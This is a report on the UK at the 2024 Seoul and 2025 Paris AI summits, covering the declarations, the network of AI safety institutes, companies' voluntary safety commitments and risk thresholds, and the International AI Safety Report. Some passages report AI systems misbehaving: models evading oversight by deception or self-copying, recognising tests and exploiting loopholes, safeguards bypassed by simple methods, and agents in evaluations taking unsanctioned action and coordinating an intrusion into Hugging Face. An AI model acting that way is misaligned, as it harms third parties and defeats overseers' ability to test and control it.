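# The UK at the Seoul and Paris AI Summits, 2024–2025

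## What the UK and South Korea agreed with other governments in Seoul

The UK and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that the UK had begun at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the third followed in Paris in February 2025. In Seoul, governments agreed how they would study and limit the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, and 16 AI companies made voluntary safety promises. The UK changed government between the Seoul and Paris summits. The new government did not sign the leaders' declaration in Paris, and three days later it removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI testing body.

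### From Bletchley to Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, convened the first AI Safety Summit (the Bletchley summit) on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration mainly covered frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, but it also included some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. The signatories worried about people misusing such models and about models slipping out of human control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

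A smaller group at Bletchley, which did not include China, went further and backed joint work on testing new models. It consisted of the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The UK government (2023) published the group's statement on the summit's second day.

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the same day to do that testing for the UK. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* explained that AISI grew out of the four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth. AISI's job was to examine models before and after release, so that developers were not "marking their own homework when it comes to safety". Hogarth recalled in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the technology department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical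 researchers. AISI had no legal power to demand models and relied on companies to share them voluntarily.

The Seoul summit came soon after Bletchley because participants there wanted to meet every six months, first in Korea and then in France, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The organisers billed Seoul as a "mini summit". Co-hosting it let Sunak ask other leaders what they had done since Bletchley, and let South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, present the new "digital norms" that the Korean government had been promoting.

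### The two days and who signed what

Sunak and Yoon co-chaired a leaders' session by video on 21 May. The next day, Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, and Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, chaired an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), split the ministers' day between AI safety and a session on "sustainability and resilience", covering energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. South Korea's foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum at the same location, with mostly the same people.

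The leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex to it, the Statement of Intent. The ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US and the EU |
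| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | The ten countries above and the EU, plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates |

The ten countries at leaders' level were the same ten that had backed joint testing at Bletchley. In closing remarks reported by The Asia Business Daily, Yoon argued that the Seoul Declaration was a step up because it raised a ministerial agreement to the level of heads of state. That is fair as a point about rank, but the number of countries backing the top-level text fell from 28 to ten.

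China is the obvious absence from the ministers' list of signatories. It had signed at Bletchley, and the hosts again invited it only to the ministers' meeting. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China joined the safety discussions in person, with people from government, universities, civil society and leading companies. The release does not list China as a signatory, but Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, states explicitly that China took part in the talks and did not sign. Neither account gives a reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had also backed the Bletchley text, are missing from the list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new on it.

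### What the signatures bind anyone to do

The UK and South Korea agreed very little with other governments in Seoul. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) states the leaders' views and aims in nine paragraphs, but sets no deadline or budget and appoints nobody to check on progress. In it, the leaders back the creation or expansion of AI safety institutes, promise to work through the UN, the G7 and the OECD, and "note" the companies' promises.

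The Statement of Intent is narrower and concerns cooperation between AISI and similar bodies in other countries. The UK announced it in stronger terms than the text uses. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* says the agreement "has committed nations to work together" to launch a network, and that the work "will include" sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders express a "shared ambition" to develop a network, and their next steps "may include" those same activities, with information about models to be shared only "as appropriate". The text therefore doesn't commit any government to launching the network or carrying out these activities.

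In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 governments planned to share test data "as appropriate" and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They acknowledged that a model able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks. They also aimed to propose thresholds at which risks from frontier AI become severe, and this was the only task they gave a deadline, the French summit.

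Soft wording is normal in summit statements, and it does not settle whether anything happens afterwards. In the case of the network, something did.

### What became of the network of institutes

AISI was the first body of its kind and had £100 million of initial funding. By the time of the summit, the US, Japan and Singapore had created their own institutes, and South Korea and Canada had announced theirs. As the Seoul meeting began, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the institutes would meet in the San Francisco area, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

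They met there for the first time in November 2024, with a slightly different membership from the Seoul list. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent and seemed likely to join, but the US announced that September that Kenya would take the last place, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounted. The network's members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. Germany and the UK later issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security in June 2026.

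In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members changed the name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name should reflect "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. AISI had dropped "safety" from its own name ten months earlier.

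By the time the network returned to Seoul in July 2026, it had finished its first guide to good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) sets out advice for independent testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out what a model can really do, keeping proper logs and making results comparable between testers. The advice is useful but rather narrow, since it gave the institutes a common account of how to run a test two years after the Statement of Intent, but they still had no common rule about what a government should do when a model fails one.

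### Safety, innovation and inclusivity

The Bletchley Declaration discussed the benefits of AI, including for inclusive growth, public services and the gap between rich and poor countries. But its agenda for frontier AI was limited to building a shared scientific understanding of safety risks and developing national policies to deal with them.

Yoon widened the agenda in his opening remarks by proposing safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). Sunak agreed, and he and Yoon had already published a joint article on the same three themes, as the Korea Economic Institute of America noted. The leaders at the summit then called the three "inter-related goals" in the Seoul Declaration, and the ministers gave each its own section of their statement.

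The ministers' idea of innovation included better access to AI resources for small firms and universities, AI in public services, and energy-saving hardware. Lee spoke afterwards of sharing "successful cases of low-power AI chips", so South Korea's industrial interests probably played a part. Inclusivity covered digital education, joint research with developing countries, and respect for different languages and cultures.

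Some critics thought the broader agenda weakened the summit. CSIS granted that the complaint "has some merit", because Bletchley's single-minded focus on safety had set it apart from other AI meetings. Attendance and press coverage were also down. The ministers' text gives the complaint less support, since it has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity, and its only dated task is about safety. The broader agenda had a larger effect on the next summit, in Paris. French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics there, and after Seoul it was hard to object that this broke with the purpose of the series.

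### What Donelan announced

Donelan also brought a set of purely British measures, starting on 20 May, the day before the summit opened.

AISI would open an office in San Francisco that summer, close to OpenAI and Anthropic, and hire a technical team and a research director there. In August 2024 Coulter reported for Reuters that the new government was considering scrapping the office, where staff would have cost more than $100,000 each. Coulter's source, one person close to the technology department, saw the motive as political, because reining in the work on existential risk was an easy way for Labour to look different from the Conservatives.

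The UK agreed a partnership with Canada on the same day. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) provided for staff secondments, shared priority access to the UK's new computing resource, and joint research on "systemic AI safety". Canada's institute later became an active member of the international network. Its paper on how much evaluators should disclose about their tests was among the papers that accompanied the 2026 guide.

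Systemic AI safety was also the subject of the £8.5 million grant programme that Donelan announced in Seoul on 22 May. AISI mostly studies what a given model can do, whereas systemic safety concerns how society's institutions and infrastructure can absorb the effects of AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gave the example of a researcher who might look for ways to stop fake images spreading on platforms, without changing the models that generate them.

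This programme continued after the election. Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, opened it to applicants in October 2024 with a first phase worth £4 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, and left the rest of the funding for later phases. Outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. In April 2025, AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* named 20 projects, each with up to £200,000. The Alan Turing Institute would study AI-made disinformation during security incidents, a team at Ulster University AI agents in judicial decisions, and researchers from the Health and Safety Executive AI at high-hazard sites. Others looked at AI in telecoms networks, wearable devices and investment advice. AISI called the awards seed grants, a fair description given the small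 sums and the number of fields covered.

### AISI's first published tests

The fourth item was a set of results from AISI's April 2024 tests of five large language models already in public use. AISI (2024) published the results the day before the summit and identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell which company had done well or badly.

AISI tested the models' cybersecurity skills with puzzles that involve finding a piece of text hidden in a computer system. It took 83 from a competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students, and wrote ten of its own that could not have leaked into the models' training data. The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles but made little progress on the university ones. AISI also asked the models more than 600 unpublished questions about chemistry and biology, and gave the same kind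 of questions to human experts, who had web access and up to an hour for each. Most models did about as well as the experts.

AISI also tested some of the models as agents, which carry out a series of steps on a computer without supervision. Two of them completed between 20% and 40% of tasks that would take a skilled software engineer less than an hour. None completed any of the longer tasks, which could take a person four to 20 hours. Finally, AISI tested the safeguards meant to make models refuse harmful requests, and found that simple methods could get round them in every model.

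AISI said its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe". Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported the results alongside a stronger criticism made three days earlier by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The institute argued that laboratory tests reveal little about how a product behaves among real users, and that a tester who depends on the companies' goodwill cannot insist on seeing a model or stop its release. It cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access they had agreed to. AISI's April 2024 tests do not answer this criticism, because all five models were already on the market.

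In November and December 2024, AISI and its US counterpart published pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, naming both. The 2024 scores quickly went out of date. The agents that AISI tested in April 2024 had often made small slips, such as syntax errors in their code, on tasks of less than an hour. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and had begun to complete cyber tasks that normally require ten years' experience. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

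### The change of government

Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024, the same day that Donelan and Lee closed the summit. Labour won on 4 July, and Donelan lost her seat. The UK ministers who had negotiated the Seoul texts, including Donelan, left office the next day, about six weeks after signing them. The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, appointed Kyle as Technology Secretary that day.

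In Kyle's first months, the government shelved £1.3 billion of technology spending, as TechRepublic's *UK Government Scraps £1.3bn Earmarked for AI and Tech Innovation* reported, including money for the national computing network that Sunak had wanted AISI to use. Coulter reported that Kyle had also dismissed Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of AISI, from his post as a senior policy adviser. Rajkumar was the only AI researcher Hogarth had found in the department a year earlier. However, Labour promised more regulation than the Conservatives had. Sunak's government had delayed new legislation for fear of harming innovation, but by October 2024 Kyle's department had committed to a law aimed at the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

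## The companies' safety commitments and the idea of a risk threshold

Sunak's government had no such law to use in Seoul, so it relied on promises. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its frontier AI, by the time of the French summit. Under such a framework, a company decides in advance how much risk is too much, makes that threshold public, and stops if it can't stay below it.

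### Who signed and who would check

Nine of the 16 companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics came from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai. Three Chinese companies had now made the commitments, although China's government had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul.

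The UK and South Korea got the companies to accept a single text, announced it jointly and tied its deadline to the next summit. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the text built on company promises from Bletchley, voluntary commitments in the US and the Hiroshima code of conduct. Some companies had little new to write. Anna Makanju of OpenAI likened the promised practices to the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had adopted the year before, and Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023.

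Neither government took on the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. The companies gave a role to their "home governments", those of the countries where they have their headquarters, which could advise on thresholds and receive confidential details. None of the 16 has its headquarters in the UK, unless one counts Google DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. The UK had therefore helped to secure the promises without gaining any particular right to check that they were kept. AISI could learn the confidential details only if a company chose to treat it as a "trusted actor". Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

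### The eight paragraphs

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V are about managing risk, VI is about accountability, and VII and VIII are about transparency.

In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of a model before they release it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well its safeguards work and the results of outside tests.

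Paragraph II requires each company to set risk thresholds, the points at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company must then monitor how close its models are to these thresholds, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations it would not accept. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The words "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II mean that a model can have a very dangerous ability and still be acceptable if its safeguards hold. Companies may also define a threshold by a model's abilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. Most chose abilities, because a company can test whether a model gives good advice on making a pathogen, but would find it much harder to estimate how many people that advice would kill.

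Paragraph III covers safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

In paragraph IV, the companies promise to set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They may continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk that low. This is the strongest promise in the text. It covers development as well as release, so a company can't satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use, and it makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. However, each company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below the threshold.

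Paragraph V is a promise to keep investing in all of this, and paragraph VI to assign staff, responsibilities and enough resources to it.

Paragraph VII commits the companies to be open with the public about how they carry out the first six paragraphs. They may withhold details that would increase risk, and commercial secrets if the harm to the company would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Both exceptions are reasonable, but the company decides when they apply, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it withheld a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. In paragraph VIII, the companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking adherence, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are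 involved.

The opening of the text also allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. Read literally, this includes paragraph IV, so the companies could revise even their promise to stop.

### The thresholds that ministers hoped to propose

If each company sets its own thresholds, each can define intolerable risk differently. Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that nobody in Seoul had agreed a common definition. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted international agreement on "red lines". The Chinese researcher Yi Zeng argued that thresholds needed to work across companies and countries.

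The next day, in paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement, ministers acknowledged their role in identifying thresholds, together with companies, researchers and civil society. They said severe risks could come from models that could "meaningfully assist" non-state groups in getting or using chemical or biological weapons (paragraph 1.3), and from models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission (paragraph 1.4). In paragraph W3, they stated "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

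These shared thresholds would have served a different purpose from the companies' own. The ministers wanted to identify the point at which a risk becomes severe without safeguards, but they did not propose to decide when a risk is intolerable or what a company must do about it. Even if they had fully succeeded, each company would still have decided for itself whether to stop.

The 27 governments and the EU do not appear to have made a joint proposal, either before Paris or since. Companies have instead set their own definitions, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares. On biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. G42's definition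 referred to someone with only introductory experience of biology. Meta asked how far a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that added little to other available tools could stay below its threshold. These definitions overlap, but a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Meta's.

### How many companies kept the promise

METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published policies. Ten were among the first 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined in February 2025. IBM and Samsung issued similar documents that METR did not include. A generous count that includes them brings the total to 12 of the first 16 signatories.

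The other four are Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR listed no policy from any of them, or from MiniMax and 01.ai. METR's list is imperfect, as its omission of IBM and Samsung shows, so one of the four may have issued something that METR did not count. Still, they had promised to publish, and two of them had expressed support in Seoul. Reid Hoffman, Inflection's co-founder, looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, and Zhipu's chief executive called robust safety measures "imperative".

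A published document may also leave out the most important parts. METR recorded whether each policy had capability thresholds and conditions for halting release and development, which are roughly what paragraphs II and IV require.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Would halt release | Would halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
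| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the 20 companies that had promised all three by then, only six had them. Even this test is lenient, because METR recorded whether a condition was present, not how strict it was. For example, xAI got a "yes" for thresholds that it "may utilize".

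Cohere is the clearest case of a company that published a framework that didn't follow the Seoul commitments. The commitments it signed call for a focus on severe risks, but its framework mostly covers everyday harms such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had hinted at this approach in Seoul when he said that companies should put the risks "most likely to create problems" first, which is a defensible view of AI risk.

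### Anthropic reaches a threshold

METR based its entry for Anthropic on a policy that the company has since rewritten. The new version faced a real test in November 2026.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, until other dangers arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

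Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company would have to achieve that gain in a single year to meet this definition.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quoted the company as saying it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

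Anthropic has done much of what paragraph II requires. It published a definition of the threshold, explained why it mattered and kept checking its position. However, it changed the definition in April and July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress holds steady or slows. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". There is a decent argument for the July change, since steady progress is not the runaway acceleration Anthropic wants to detect. But a company that can change a threshold as it approaches it has a lot of control over when it crosses it.

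In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could speed up other developers. Letting a trusted outsider see what the public can't is how paragraph VII should work, but, as Zinner noted, the redactions also prevent readers from assessing the forecasts behind the November decision. In the filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

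Under paragraph IV, if Anthropic crosses a threshold, it must follow the process it has set out and continue only if it judges that safeguards keep the remaining risk below an intolerable level. Crossing a threshold therefore does not by itself require a halt. Under the process in its policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, test its models for dangerous goals, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

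The promise to halt has mostly disappeared. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model beyond a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. Anthropic removed that rule in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current policy recommends what any developer should prove at each threshold, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

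Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in only two situations. Either it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Both situations are unlikely in a close race between companies that keep secrets from each other. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" but does not commit to it. Its policy therefore no longer contains what paragraph IV describes, although Anthropic published the change and the reasons for it, as the escape clause requires.

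A company can still do better than it has promised. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Paragraph IV covers more than general release, and a company that pauses release can go on training models and using them internally. That month, Anthropic's chief executive called stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

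### Whether voluntary promises are worth having

The obvious objection to the Seoul commitments is that nobody can enforce them, since the text contains no penalty and a company can rewrite its promises. Anthropic's change of policy is awkward for defenders of voluntary promises because Anthropic had the longest record of making them. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked how far the company had broken its word and how far it had benefited from people who had acted on its promises. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them, but granted that it had been easy to get a different impression. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it strengthens the objection,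 because if everyone should have known that the promise to stop depended on competitors, the promise never offered much assurance in a race.

Defenders of such promises reply that they spread good habits, which lawmakers can then make compulsory. Amodei says that people who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. Some supporters of the Seoul commitments expected from the start that law would follow. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the scientific report for the summits, welcomed the promises but thought they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped they would lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

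To some extent they were right. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one higher than the model has yet reached. California's SB 53, in force since 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The resemblance to paragraph II is clear, but it doesn't prove that Seoul was the source. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the summit probably contributed by making them normal for companies that had never had one.

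SB 53 also lets developers choose their own thresholds. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, called it far weaker than SB 1047, a California bill that Anthropic had opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024. A legal duty to comply with one's own framework is a real improvement on the Seoul commitments, because a company can no longer ignore the framework it has published. The duty helps much less when the company changes the framework, as Anthropic did. Amodei now wants legislation to limit the speed of AI development, including by preventing AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits would address Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its promise, because they would bind its competitors too.

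## The scientific report the UK commissioned

Any threshold or limit for AI depends on evidence about what the models can do. The governments at Bletchley agreed to build a shared account of that evidence, and the UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, and the full International AI Safety Report followed just before the Paris summit.

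### Who wrote it and who could change it

Bengio had 16 writers for the interim version, most of them from universities and research institutes. AISI housed the secretariat, which ran the project with Mila, the Montreal AI institute where Bengio was scientific director. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the OECD for the full version. According to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the panel helped set the scope and later commented on the whole draft, but the writers had "full discretion over its content".

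The UK government claimed in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that there was "no industry or government influence". That is a slight exaggeration. The American on the panel worked for the US Department of Commerce, the first British member was the government's own chief scientific adviser, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu reviewed the full version. Governments and companies could argue for changes but could not insist on any. Yi Zeng represented China on the panel, although China was not among the Seoul signatories.

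The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* says the effort was modelled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Neither the IPCC nor the AI report recommends policies. Governments must unanimously approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but no government approves any line of the AI report.

This made Bengio's group much faster. It finished an interim version about six months after Bletchley, while a full IPCC assessment takes years. But it also made the findings easier for governments to ignore. A government that has approved a sentence about rising seas in an IPCC report can hardly dispute it later. Ministers could praise the AI report without accepting any of its findings, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

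### The evidence in May 2024

The UK published the interim version of the report on 17 May 2024 for presentation at the Seoul summit, which opened four days later. Seventy-five experts contributed to it. The report divides the risks into three classes: malicious use, where people deliberately use AI to do harm; malfunctions, where AI causes harm that nobody intended; and systemic risks, such as job losses or the dependence of many banks and hospitals on the same few models.

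The report made cautious claims about the dangers that had most worried governments at Bletchley. It said AI could help with parts of a cyber attack, such as tricking people into giving up information, but found no "substantial evidence" that it could automate sophisticated cyber tasks. It also found no strong evidence that AI helped people to make biological weapons. The few available studies did not clearly show that models made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did.

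Loss of control meant a future in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once they were clearly causing harm. Experts broadly agreed that the models of early 2024 lacked the abilities to cause this. They disagreed about how plausible it was for later models, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent.

These findings all concerned the models of the time, and some rested on very little testing. The report noted that hardly anyone had assessed future large-scale biological threats, so these were hard to rule out. It stated more firmly that developers understood little about how their own models worked, that tests were spot checks that often missed hazards, and that no known method gave strong assurance against harm.

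### The full report, o3 and Paris

The full version, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed on 29 January 2025. It puts the number of contributing experts at 96, which the UK government rounded up to 100. The report kept the three classes of risk but was reorganised for policymakers. It also highlighted gaps in the evidence, added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and noted that many companies were now investing in agents.

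The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before governments received it. In the meantime, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them. On several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, o3 did much better than any earlier model. On one test, it made a breakthrough that many experts, Bengio included, had until recently thought out of reach. The results suggested that developers could get past some old limits by letting a model use more computing power on each problem. Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the writers assessed its risks, so the report was already partly out of date when it was published.

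Peter Kyle welcomed the report but announced no measures in response to its findings. In the UK government's press release, he spoke first of economic growth, public services and living standards, and then said that "safety must be baked in from the outset". He said the evidence would help decision-makers "seize the opportunities of AI". In a joint foreword, Kyle and Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, wrote that nobody would adopt the technology without safety.

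Chappaz expected the report to inform "crucial discussions" at the Paris summit. It was presented there in February 2025, but critics complained that the summit gave it little attention. The complaint seems largely fair if attention means acting on the findings. In its own account, the UK government says only that the report "was presented" in Paris and mentions no resulting decision. The report's more than 200 pages of evidence also did not lead ministers to agree on the shared risk thresholds they had discussed in Seoul. In the summit's defence, the report contained no recommendations for leaders to adopt. The UK and the other governments at Bletchley had chosen to commission evidence, which somebody else had to turn into proposals.

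### Which early findings have been overtaken

After o3, a yearly report was too slow, so Bengio's group began publishing shorter Key Updates. According to an abstract published by Mila, important changes could happen within months or even weeks. The first update, in October 2025, covered models that reason step by step and work alone for longer, and what this meant for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

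The second full report came out in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

The May 2024 finding on cyber attacks has held up least well. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in real operations. An AI agent outperformed about 95% of the teams at a major cybersecurity contest in 2025, according to Vietnam Investment Review. The think tank BISI noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AISI had found models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from 10% in early 2024. Those tasks are not sophisticated, but by then AISI had also seen models complete some expert-level ones.

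The evidence on biological weapons has changed less. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such a weapon. This doesn't prove that a model has helped anyone do so, but it reflects much greater concern than the interim report's comparison with an internet search.

On loss of control, the 2026 report described models as increasingly likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents showed some of the abilities that a loss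 of control would require, although society did not lose control of AI that month.

The warnings about safety methods have proved much more accurate. In May 2024 the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* said that tests often missed hazards, and by 2026 it had become harder to test systems reliably before release.

### Did training compute grow as projected?

The interim report also projected growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. If recent trends continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use 40 to 100 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive models published in 2023. This range follows from the growth in training compute, which had been about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years. The report also projected that training methods would become 3 to 20 times more efficient,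 so the combined effect would be like having 120 to 2,000 times the compute.

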